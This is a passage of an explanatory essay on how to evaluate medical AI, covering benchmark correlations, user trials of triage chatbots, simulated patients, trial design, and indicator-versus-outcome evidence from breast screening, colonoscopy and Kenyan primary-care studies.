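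An earlier paper, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), reports reversals in medical images. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, some models gained accuracy on slides from new hospitals while losing it on slides from familiar ones. The same happened to some degree on four of five other datasets. Some of these models came from a training method meant to produce varied solutions, so someone who compared only conventionally trained models might miss the pattern.

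A clinic network needs to know whether its patients differ from the test cases in a way that removes a clue the model might be using. If they differ only slightly, the ranking will probably hold. If the developer tested an assistant on notes that doctors wrote after making a diagnosis, but the clinics will use it before diagnosis, the network should test it again on unfinished notes.

### Better is not the same as safe enough

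The network can't decide whether to deploy the best assistant from a rank correlation alone, even a perfect one. If every system did 30 points worse in clinics than on the exam, the order would stay the same and the correlation would be 1. Similarly, in the planning track of the maintenance contest, the rankings held up fairly well on the hidden tasks, but the average score fell by 11 points. In the hospital-record test, the best of the seven models was right for fewer than half of the patients.

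On NOHARM, the share of cases in which a system's advice could have caused severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Even 2.9% may be too high for a clinic that intends to follow the advice without checking it. That rate may be acceptable if the alternative is no advice, since doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of the cases. These percentages come from experts' judgements of written answers, so they aren't rates of harm to real patients.

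A correlation of 0.59 is too weak for an evaluator to predict a model's actual level of performance from its score. Suppose models' accuracy on a clinical task has a standard deviation of 15 points. Knowing a model's MedQA score multiplies that by √(1 − 0.59²), which reduces it to about 12 points. If the best prediction for a model is 75% accuracy, the true figure could still be anywhere from about 51% to 99%. The network would therefore have to measure the assistant's error rate on its own cases.

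## Testing the system with the people who will use it

An error rate measured on a clinic's own cases can still mislead if the test was run without users, because it leaves out what people tell the model and what they do with its reply. Even experts can do much worse with an AI system's help than the system does alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists who had AI help read chest X-rays no better than those without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone.

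Evaluators can run a randomized test to measure how using the system affects people's results. They recruit people like the eventual users, randomly assign some to use the system and the rest to work as usual, and compare how well the two groups do on realistic tasks.

### How to build a user test

Bean and colleagues tested whether language models could help the public decide what to do about a medical problem. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and balanced the groups to resemble the national population. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action. Each scenario included irrelevant details, such as what the person was studying at university, so participants had to work out what to mention.

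Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and they listed the medical conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, had listed the plausible conditions for each scenario. A participant's list counted as correct if it included at least one of those conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally used at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. A health service needs this comparison because people without a chatbot have other ways to look for information. If the control group had received no help, a chatbot could have looked useful while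 being worse than a web search.

The researchers also registered their design and analysis plan before collecting data, which kept them from choosing whichever scoring rule gave the most striking result. To help explain their findings, they later added their tests of the models without human users.

### Worse than a web search

Raman and colleagues reconstructed their chain from this trial. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did so in 47%, according to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

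The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action. Around 43% of answers were correct, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The scoring rule partly explains the 60-point gap between the models and their users. Someone who lists many conditions has more chances to match the doctors' list, and participants listed only 1.33 on average. The course of action is a fairer comparison because it allows only one answer. On that question, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time and their users at most 44.2%, a gap of about 12 points.

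The chatbots didn't help, although a test of the models alone would have suggested that they would, because the models' score of 56% was well above the control group's result. That test would still have given some warning, since 56% is a poor score for a system that tells people whether to call an ambulance.

Participants who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group at choosing care and worse at naming conditions, yet they were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes. Asking users for their opinion wouldn't have revealed these results.

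### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much was lost before users gave their final answers:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
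| Relevant conditions per final answer (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |

Command R+ did worst when tested alone and best in conversation with users, yet its users listed the fewest relevant conditions. The differences between models are small enough that the order could be due to chance. Still, nothing here suggests that the model that scored best alone would have given users the best results.

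The researchers also read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person given the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Leaving out one word could change the advice a user gets from a chatbot. *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (The New York Times, 2026) includes transcripts in which two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario came from bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told the first to rest in a dark room and the second to go to an emergency room. Only the second had written that the headache came on suddenly. A sudden start is an important warning sign, so the model had some reason to treat the messages differently,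 but it should have asked the first person how the headache began before giving advice.

The models made other errors. Two focused too much on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. In one conversation, a model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

Users were also poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Two participants seemed to have trusted the chatbot because it came across as human, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident".

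### Exam questions and simulated patients

The trial also tests two indicators that are easier to measure. The first is a model's score on 236 MedQA exam questions, which Bean and colleagues selected because they mentioned the conditions relevant to their scenarios. If exam scores predict how well users do, a model's users should do best on the topics where the model scores highest.

The models' scores on the exam questions were largely uncorrelated with the accuracy of their users' answers. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were correct. The pass mark for a human candidate is roughly 60%, so a developer could have reported a comfortable pass on a topic where most users' answers were wrong.

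Some of the exam scores are very noisy, which hides correlations. Only 6 questions were about tinnitus, for example, and a model with a true accuracy of 80% could easily score from 50% to 100% on them. The result also doesn't contradict Kim and Yoon's correlation of 0.59, because they compared many models, whereas this test compared topics within each of three models. An exam might help rank models without helping to predict which patients a model will fail.

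The other indicator came from simulated patients, which are attractive because they can hold thousands of conversations overnight. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and had it consult each of the three models. They ran 300 of these conversations.

| | Simulated patients | Real participants |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 60.7% | Under 34.5% |
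| Chose the right course of action | 57.3% | Under 44.2% |

The simulated patients were also far too consistent. Each scenario ran ten times with each model, and in 26 of the 30 pairings of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Real people given the same scenario behaved in many different ways.

The researchers fitted a line relating real users' accuracy to simulated users' accuracy to see whether the simulation could at least identify the difficult scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real users did too. For the course of action, the slopes for the three models were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20. For naming conditions, all three were slightly below zero. Each line was fitted to only ten scenarios, and the margins of error range from 0.25 to 0.51, so the analysis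 could have missed a modest relationship.

An evaluator who ran the simulation would still have learned that accuracy drops in conversation, because it was 60.7% with simulated patients and 94.9% when the models worked alone. But they would have underestimated the drop and had little idea which scenarios it affected most. Simulated patients are an inexpensive way to find faults before recruiting anyone, though a good result with them is weak evidence that real people will do well.

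### What conversations alone can reveal

Evaluators can find some of these problems without observing anyone's final decision. Raman and colleagues trace 31 of the 61 points lost to "task assumptions", which evaluators can test with conversation data, and the other 30 to "outcome assumptions", which they can test only with data on what people do afterwards.

It makes sense for evaluators to start by collecting a modest sample of real messages and conversations, measuring how far accuracy drops, and fixing what they can. They then pay for a behavioural study or a randomized trial only if the system performs well in those conversations. Raman and colleagues argue that this order keeps costs down, because the early steps need only a few samples and show which expensive experiment is worth running.

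The two kinds of assumption are harder to separate than the near-even split suggests, and Raman and colleagues acknowledge that real cases lie on a spectrum. Their analysis counts a conversation as successful if the model suggested a relevant condition, even if it also suggested wrong ones. But an evaluator could see from the transcripts alone that only 34% of the suggestions were correct, which is much closer to the users' eventual results. An evaluator who scored the conversations more strictly might therefore be able to predict some of the 30 points. Someone would have to check this in another trial, since one close match could easily be a coincidence.

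Raman and colleagues also suggest designing a product so that users' decisions match the model's, for example with reminders. That helps only if the model is usually right. If every participant in this trial had given the model all the facts and followed its advice, only about 56% would have chosen the right course of action.

### Newer models

The models in the trial are out of date. Bean and colleagues accept that newer ones will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. When the old models had the facts, they named a right condition 95% of the time, so their lack of medical knowledge wasn't the main reason users failed to name one. To help users more, a newer model would have to get more information from them and explain its answers better.

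In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues checked whether recent models ask questions before giving advice. In July 2026 they gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models four scripted cases, most of which began with a harmless-sounding message. In one case, the patient blamed vomiting on food poisoning and only later revealed that they had diabetes and had skipped their insulin, a combination that can be fatal.

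In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and case, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. All three models suggested treatment for a muscle strain to someone with a sore leg before asking about blood clots. They were more careful with a patient who opened with "chest hurt", which suggests that the wording of the first message triggers their caution.

A short instruction to ask questions first reduced the 9 cases to none. But the models still didn't always ask the right questions, and only one of the three began the vomiting case by asking about long-term illness or medication. Once a patient stated a dangerous plan, the models corrected it in 8 of 9 cases without the instruction and in all 9 with it. Hua and colleagues ran each case only once per model and used no human participants, so their study shows that the old fault persists but not how many people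 it would mislead.

Newer products can also fail in tests that involve no users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of the health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The test used 60 cases written by clinicians, and the product recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies.

The closest repeat of the British trial took place in China between April and July 2025. In it, 6,360 people made an initial guess about one of 48 short cases, then used either a DeepSeek model or a search engine and answered again. Recording the first guess lets the researchers measure how much each person improved. The registry entry, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

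### Real symptoms and guided interviews

Another objection is that the participants were not ill. They received £2.25 each to act out a written case, and some may have put in little effort. The control group worked under the same conditions, so these conditions don't explain why chatbot users did worse than people with a search engine. They could explain part of the gap in performance between the models alone and their users. Real patients might do better because they can feel where the pain is and have more reason to read the reply, or worse because they are frightened or in pain and have no written summary to consult.

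Participants also used a plain chat window, where the user decides what to talk about, whereas a doctor would interview the patient. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on people with real symptoms. Google used the Fitbit app to randomly assign 13,917 people to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four asked for more information, using either a doctor's standard questions or questions the chatbot chose itself.

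All four guided versions were more accurate than the plain chat. The versions with standard questions included the person's actual diagnosis among their five suggestions 78% of the time, compared with 72% for those that chose their own questions. This difference could be due to chance. The plain version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model by 2026, so a developer may be able to improve a chatbot considerably just by changing its instructions.

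These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the gap between models and users has closed. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what people concluded from it or did next, and they had no comparison group without AI. They could check accuracy only for the 1,228 people (about 9%) who reported a diagnosis from a clinician. Some of those people may have known their diagnosis before they described their symptoms, which would have made the chatbot's task easier.

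Other studies with real patients leave the same question open. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, 2026) describes a chatbot that interviewed urgent-care patients before their appointments. The safety supervisors watching the conversations never had to stop one, but the study had no control group.

Results also depend on who the users are. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial in which 34 students with a language model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can recognise a sensible answer, which may be why they benefited when the British public didn't. A clinic network shouldn't assume that its clinicians would perform like either group.

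No published trial appears to have repeated the British comparison with members of the public and the latest models, so it isn't known whether the gap has shrunk. The evidence suggests that guided interviews recover some of the information that users leave out, but it's still unclear whether people then make better decisions than they would with a search engine.

### Design choices for a new test

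*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for experiments of this kind. Researchers also call these experiments uplift studies, particularly when they examine whether AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks. Several of the guidelines address problems that are rare in drug trials.

The product can change during the experiment. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version, but evaluators can't always do this. Hua and colleagues tested OpenAI's "chat-latest", a label for whichever model the company currently offers, so no one can be sure of repeating their test on the same model.

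People in the control group may use AI anyway. How much this matters depends on what the study is meant to find out. If a health service wants to know whether its chatbot improves on what people do now, and many already ask a chatbot, the control group should be free to do the same. If it wants to know the effect of AI itself, it has to keep the control group from using AI. In either case, the researchers should record what people used, as Bean and colleagues did in a survey afterwards.

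Some participants will also ignore the tool or rush through the task. Removing them can bias the result if the rule differs between groups. The Chinese trial excluded people in the search group who finished in under three minutes and people in the AI group who finished in under six. The limits may differ because using a chatbot takes longer, but the stricter one could also remove more careless people from the AI group and make the tool look better. Analysing everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to is safer, since careless people will use the finished product too.

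For a new claim that AI causes some effect, the guidelines set the accepted risk of a false positive at 0.5% instead of the usual 5%, which requires a trial about 1.7 times as large. Suppose a clinic network tests its assistant on written cases, and clinicians without it choose the right treatment 60% of the time. By the standard formula, detecting a rise to 70% with 80% power takes about 350 answers per group at the 5% level and 600 at the 0.5% level.

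If each clinician answers 12 cases, answers from the same clinician will resemble one another. With a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.05 = 1.55. The network would then need about 46 clinicians per group at the 5% level, or 78 at the 0.5% level. Penda's trial had 103 clinicians in total, enough for two groups of 46 but not two groups of 78.

The stricter level makes sense for a developer who wants to advertise a benefit, but it is wrong for a network checking for harm, because a trial of the same size would then be more likely to miss a real decline in the quality of clinicians' decisions. The network should set its stopping rule separately and make it easier to trigger.

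Written cases can't show whether patients recover. That requires a trial that follows patients, but a user test is cheap enough to run first. Payments to the 1,298 participants in the British trial came to about £2,900, at £2.25 each, so cost is a weak reason for a company that can afford to train or license a medical chatbot to test the model without users.

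## Measuring the indicator and the outcome in the same trial

A trial with real patients can measure both an indicator and the outcome it is supposed to predict. If the indicator improves but patients do no better, either the indicator is misleading or the trial was too small to detect the benefit. Researchers have compared the two for AI tools in breast screening, colonoscopy and primary care, although the best outcome figures for colonoscopy still come from a computer model.

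### Breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or AI-supported screening. The software marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest, as Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* explains.

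The indicator was the number of cancers found at screening. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report 338 cancers among 53,043 women screened with AI support and 262 among 52,872 screened without it, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). False alarms hardly changed, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

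Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients. The extra invasive cancers were mostly small and had not reached the lymph nodes, so the AI may have caught dangerous tumours early, or it may have found slow ones that would never have caused harm. The number of cancers detected can't show which happened. The researchers had therefore chosen interval cancers, the ones that screening misses, as the main outcome, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) confirmed in their interim report.

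Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support (about 82 women) and 1.76 without it (about 93). The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit, an 18% increase, is just inside the trial's 20% margin, so AI support counts as no worse under the trial's criterion.

MASAI did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, although a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) credits AI with "a 12% reduction in interval cancers". A 12% reduction is the best single estimate, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. If AI support made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 41% of such trials. By the standard sample-size formula, confirming a 12% reduction would require about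 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as MASAI had.

Gommers and colleagues did find a statistically significant rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%. This sounds like separate evidence that screening missed fewer cancers, but most of it is the indicator again. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

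262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. So about 4.6 of the 6.7 points come from finding more cancers at screening, and only about 2.1 from having fewer interval cancers.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up in the next two years. The next screening would probably have found some of the other 65, in which case AI found them earlier. Others might never have caused symptoms. Results from the next round would help to show how many were of each kind, because if AI mostly found cancers earlier, there should be fewer left to find in the group screened with AI.

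*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) had earlier forecast AI's effect on interval cancers, using the previous mammograms of 429 women who later developed them. The AI gave a third of the women the highest risk score and marked the right spot in 83, or 19% of the total, according to the summary in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. That 19% was the forecast reduction, which fell to 11% or 5% with stricter thresholds for calling women back. MASAI's result is compatible with all three forecasts, so it can't show which was right.

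Interval cancers are also only an indicator, because the purpose of screening is to prevent deaths. Kristina Lång, MASAI's senior researcher, told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality", and interval cancers do tend to be aggressive. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the faster-growing types (43 compared with 59), but either difference could be due to chance. A health ministry can reasonably conclude from MASAI that AI can take over much of the second radiologist's work without a large rise in missed cancers, but it can't yet conclude that AI saves lives.

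### Colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes growths called polyps. Adenomas are the most important polyps because some of them turn into cancer. AI software draws a box on the video around anything that looks like a polyp.

The usual indicator is the adenoma detection rate, the share of a doctor's patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Good evidence supports using it to compare doctors. Using ten years of follow-up, researchers in Amsterdam found that patients of doctors with high detection rates were better protected against later bowel cancer, according to GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate*.

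AI clearly raises the adenoma detection rate. In *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) reviews 44 randomized trials with more than 30,000 patients. With AI, doctors found an adenoma in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it. But the share of patients in whom they found an advanced growth, the kind most likely to become cancer, rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%, while the share in whom they found a harmless polyp rose from 28.8% to 34.0%.

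None of the 44 trials measured cancer or deaths. Researchers instead simulated ten years of follow-up for 100,000 people aged 60 to 69:

| Per 10,000 patients over ten years | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 |
| Patients needing follow-up colonoscopies | – | 635 more |

That is about 58 extra people in follow-up for each cancer prevented. Even this estimate may be too favourable, because the model's link between detection rates and cancer comes from a study that compared doctors. The model assumes that a doctor who reaches a higher rate with software protects patients as well as one who reaches it without it.

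A doctor who finds many adenomas probably also withdraws the camera slowly, looks behind folds and notices flat growths that others miss. The detection rate predicts cancer partly because it reflects all of this. Software can raise the rate by pointing out tiny polyps without improving the rest of the examination, as in this example with invented numbers:

| Doctor | Patients with an adenoma found | Dangerous growths missed per 10,000 patients | Later cancers, if one in ten missed growths becomes cancer |
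|---|---|---|---|
| Less careful | 30% | 400 | 40 |
| More careful | 40% | 200 | 20 |
| Less careful, with AI | 40% | 380 | 38 |

From comparing the two doctors, one would expect a rise from 30% to 40% to prevent 20 cancers, but the same rise with AI prevents two. Shahnaz Sultan, who helped write the American guideline, thinks current software resembles this example. "Right now, AI is detecting easy-to-detect lesions," Sultan said in a press release quoted by Patient Care Online (2025).

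The case for the software is that small adenomas sometimes become cancer and doctors miss many of them. ESGE estimates that AI cuts the share of adenomas that doctors miss from 35% to 16%. The software benefits patients if even a few of the extra adenomas it helps find would have become dangerous before the next examination.

Expert panels have disagreed about how far to trust the detection rate as an indicator. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* makes no recommendation either way. It accepts the detection rate as "an important surrogate outcome" but finds the evidence on cancer itself very uncertain. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) makes a weak recommendation against routine use, based on the 44 trials and the simulation.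 ESGE used the same evidence and made a weak recommendation in favour, by 13 votes to 6. The majority put more weight on possibly avoiding cancer, and the minority on sparing people unnecessary follow-up.

Newer studies have mostly added evidence about the indicator. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a trial in which the US Veterans Health Administration randomly chose 42 of its facilities to receive the software and compared them with 97 others. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% without it. The number of cancers found didn't differ significantly. The software also didn't help doctors find more serrated lesions, another type of growth that can become cancer.

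The study also shows how software can weaken an indicator. Among doctors whose detection rate had been below a 40% benchmark, 55% reached it once their facility had the software, compared with 20% elsewhere. A detection rate above 40% is now weaker evidence that a doctor is careful, unless it comes from examinations without AI. The Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy the software for all its facilities, based on the detection rates and a survey of its doctors.

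One large study does report fewer cancers. It compared American patients who had colonoscopies in 2015–2019 with similar patients who had them in 2022–2025, when AI was spreading. The share who developed bowel cancer 6 to 36 months later was 47% lower in the later group (0.11% versus 0.21%), according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026).

AI is unlikely to explain most of that decline. The simulation predicts that cancers after colonoscopy would fall by only about a third, even if every examination used AI. The lead researcher acknowledges that training and guidelines also changed between the two periods. Patients examined in 2025 can't have had 36 months of follow-up by May 2026, which would make the later rate look lower unless the researchers corrected for it.

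Better evidence will come from a large European trial that is measuring cancer cases and deaths (the limbic, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*). In the meantime, Britain's health guidance body, NICE, allows six of these AI tools for most patients "during the evidence generation period" (*Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps*, 2026). The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy put its own draft guidance out for comment until July 2026 (ASGE, 2026).

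### Primary care in Kenya

Penda's clinics have tested their AI assistant twice. In early 2025 the network gave it to a random half of its clinicians, and 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of the 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but their patients were not clearly more likely to feel better.

The error rates help explain why. Korom and colleagues calculate that the assistant prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. If that was a 13% reduction, clinicians without the assistant must have made a treatment error in about 57% of visits. Yet only 4.3% of their patients said they weren't feeling better eight days later, so most of the errors did not keep patients ill for long. Alastair Denniston, a researcher on the later trial, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved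 clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many people come to a clinic with conditions that clear up by themselves.

This limits how much the assistant could achieve. If treatment errors were to blame for every patient who wasn't feeling better, preventing 13% of the errors would reduce the 4.3% only to about 3.8%. The reduction could be larger if the assistant mainly caught the most dangerous errors, and smaller if some patients stayed ill for other reasons.

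The error counts are uncertain too. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only slightly more often than chance would predict. Ratings by language models showed a larger benefit than the physicians' ratings did, with a 21.5% fall in treatment errors according to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may be the reason, since a language model had also been checking the notes during the visit. Clinicians may have learned to write notes that language models rate highly. OpenAI, which makes the model behind the assistant, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

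The second study, the randomized trial by Agweyu and colleagues funded by the Gates Foundation, had a clinical main outcome. Physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were each about 1.7 times as high with the assistant. But checks on particular conditions showed no clear improvement in treatment. Among patients with a high fever, for example, 76% received antibiotics from clinicians with the assistant and 79% from those without it. Some of these checks covered only a few hundred patients, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

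Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the assistant (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0%). The raw failure rate was slightly lower without the assistant, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.77 for treatment failure, which favours the assistant.

The two results can point in opposite directions because the groups saw patients in different places. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients with the assistant but only 9% of those without it, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, whatever the clinician does, the group with more patients there will look worse. Invented figures for two clinics show how:

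| | Failures without the assistant | Failures with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 20 of 500 (4.0%) | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 15 of 1,500 (1.0%) | 4 of 500 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 35 of 2,000 (1.8%) | 49 of 2,000 (2.5%) |

The assistant does better in each clinic but worse overall, a pattern called Simpson's paradox. The real data fit this pattern, since the estimates favoured the assistant in 14 of the 16 clinics. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model. A future trial could avoid much of the problem by balancing the two groups within each clinic.

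Reports of the trial gave different impressions depending on which figure they used. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham gave only the raw rates, which might lead a reader to think the assistant had made things slightly worse.

The adjusted result does not establish whether there is a benefit, because its confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08. In absolute terms, the range is from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is "probably modest", but 13 fewer would be a large improvement when treatment fails for only about 20 patients in 1,000.

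The trial was too small to detect the effect expected from the earlier study. If 13% fewer treatment errors meant 13% fewer failures, the trial would have needed about 134,000 patients, based on the sample-size formula and the trial's allowance for clustering. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000.

The control group may also have benefited from the assistant. Enrolment began in the same network four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some control clinicians had probably just used the assistant for weeks. Clinicians in that rollout had learned to avoid mistakes before it flagged them. The share of their visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. If those who joined the control group kept these habits, the trial would understate the assistant's effect on clinicians who have never used it.

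Treatment failure is also an imperfect outcome. In the 2025 study, patients who received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted. If a clinician follows an assistant's advice not to prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic, a dissatisfied patient could therefore return to the clinic. Expert review of each reported failure in the trial should have reduced this problem but may not have removed it.

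### Whether clinicians followed the advice

In the randomized trial, physicians reviewed 1,000 cases in which the assistant had raised a red alert. They rated 92% of its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 72% of cases.

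During the 2025 rollout, the software also ran silently for clinicians without access to it, so Penda could count the alerts they would have seen. In the first month, between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so clinicians with the assistant were mostly ignoring it. Penda then made the software faster, coached its clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the assistant and stayed at 40% among the others.

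Treatment errors followed the same pattern. The assistant reduced them by 4% in the first month, a difference that could be due to chance, and by 13% after the coaching. Penda didn't randomize the coaching, and clinicians might have improved anyway as they got used to the software. But the model didn't change, so testing it alone would have given the same result in both periods.

One death during the first month shows what can happen when clinicians don't follow the assistant's advice. An infant came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the assistant raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Alerts were not displaying reliably at the time, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw these.

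### Why gains on an indicator may not reach patients

The results from Sweden and Kenya are more alike than their reception suggests:

| | Breast screening | Colonoscopy | Primary care in Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the indicator | 29% more cancers found | 21% more patients with an adenoma found | 13% fewer treatment errors (2025 study) |
| Change in the outcome | 12% fewer interval cancers | 13% fewer bowel cancers, from a model | 23% lower odds of treatment failure (2026 trial) |
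| 95% confidence interval | 35% fewer to 18% more | – | 45% lower to 8% higher |

In both trials the best estimate favours AI, but the interval includes the possibility of no effect. People treated MASAI as a success largely because it was designed to show that AI was no worse, while the Kenyan trial was designed to show that AI was better. Under MASAI's 20% margin, the Kenyan assistant would have passed too, with more room to spare. Agweyu and colleagues had set no such margin in advance, so they can't claim this as a finding. Being no worse also matters more in Sweden, where AI replaced nearly half of the radiologists' readings, than in Kenya, where it supplemented the clinician's work.

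The evidence is still stronger for breast screening, because its indicator is closer to its outcome. When a radiologist finds a tumour at screening, that tumour can't later appear as an interval cancer. Removing a small adenoma makes a difference only if it would otherwise have grown for years and escaped later examinations. In Kenya, a better treatment plan helps only if the patient gets the drug, takes it and would not have recovered without it.

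Improving even a closely related indicator does little for the outcome when the outcome has little room to improve. In the Swedish forecast, two-thirds of the women with interval cancers did not get the highest risk score on their earlier mammogram, so AI had little chance of catching those cancers. Penda's network already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, and about 98% of patients there avoided treatment failure without the assistant. The same software might help more in clinics where care is worse, though getting clinicians there to use it could be harder.

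Acting on a system's output helps patients only if the output is clinically important. In colonoscopy, doctors can remove a polyp as soon as the software points it out, so they act on almost every detection. But they remove harmless polyps as readily as dangerous ones, and the patients then need more follow-up. At Penda, the advice is mostly sound, but clinicians often don't follow it. Managers can address this problem by coaching clinicians, but coaching wouldn't make it useful to remove harmless polyps.

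Three tools are far too few to show that gains on an indicator reliably predict gains on an outcome across many interventions, a property called trial-level surrogacy, but they do suggest how to design a more informative trial. A clinic network could follow up only patients whose visits trigger a red alert, and run the software silently in the control group to identify equivalent patients. In the 2025 study, treatment errors fell by 18% in visits with a red alert about treatment, compared with 13% overall.

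If treatment fails for 3% of these patients and the assistant prevents 18% of the failures, the trial would need to follow about 43,000 people instead of 134,000. At 90 patients per clinician, that would still require about 475 clinicians, so Penda would need partners. The network would also have to select patients by an early alert based on symptoms and vital signs. Clinicians who have learned from the assistant trigger fewer alerts later in the visit, so patients selected by those later alerts would not be comparable with those in the control group.

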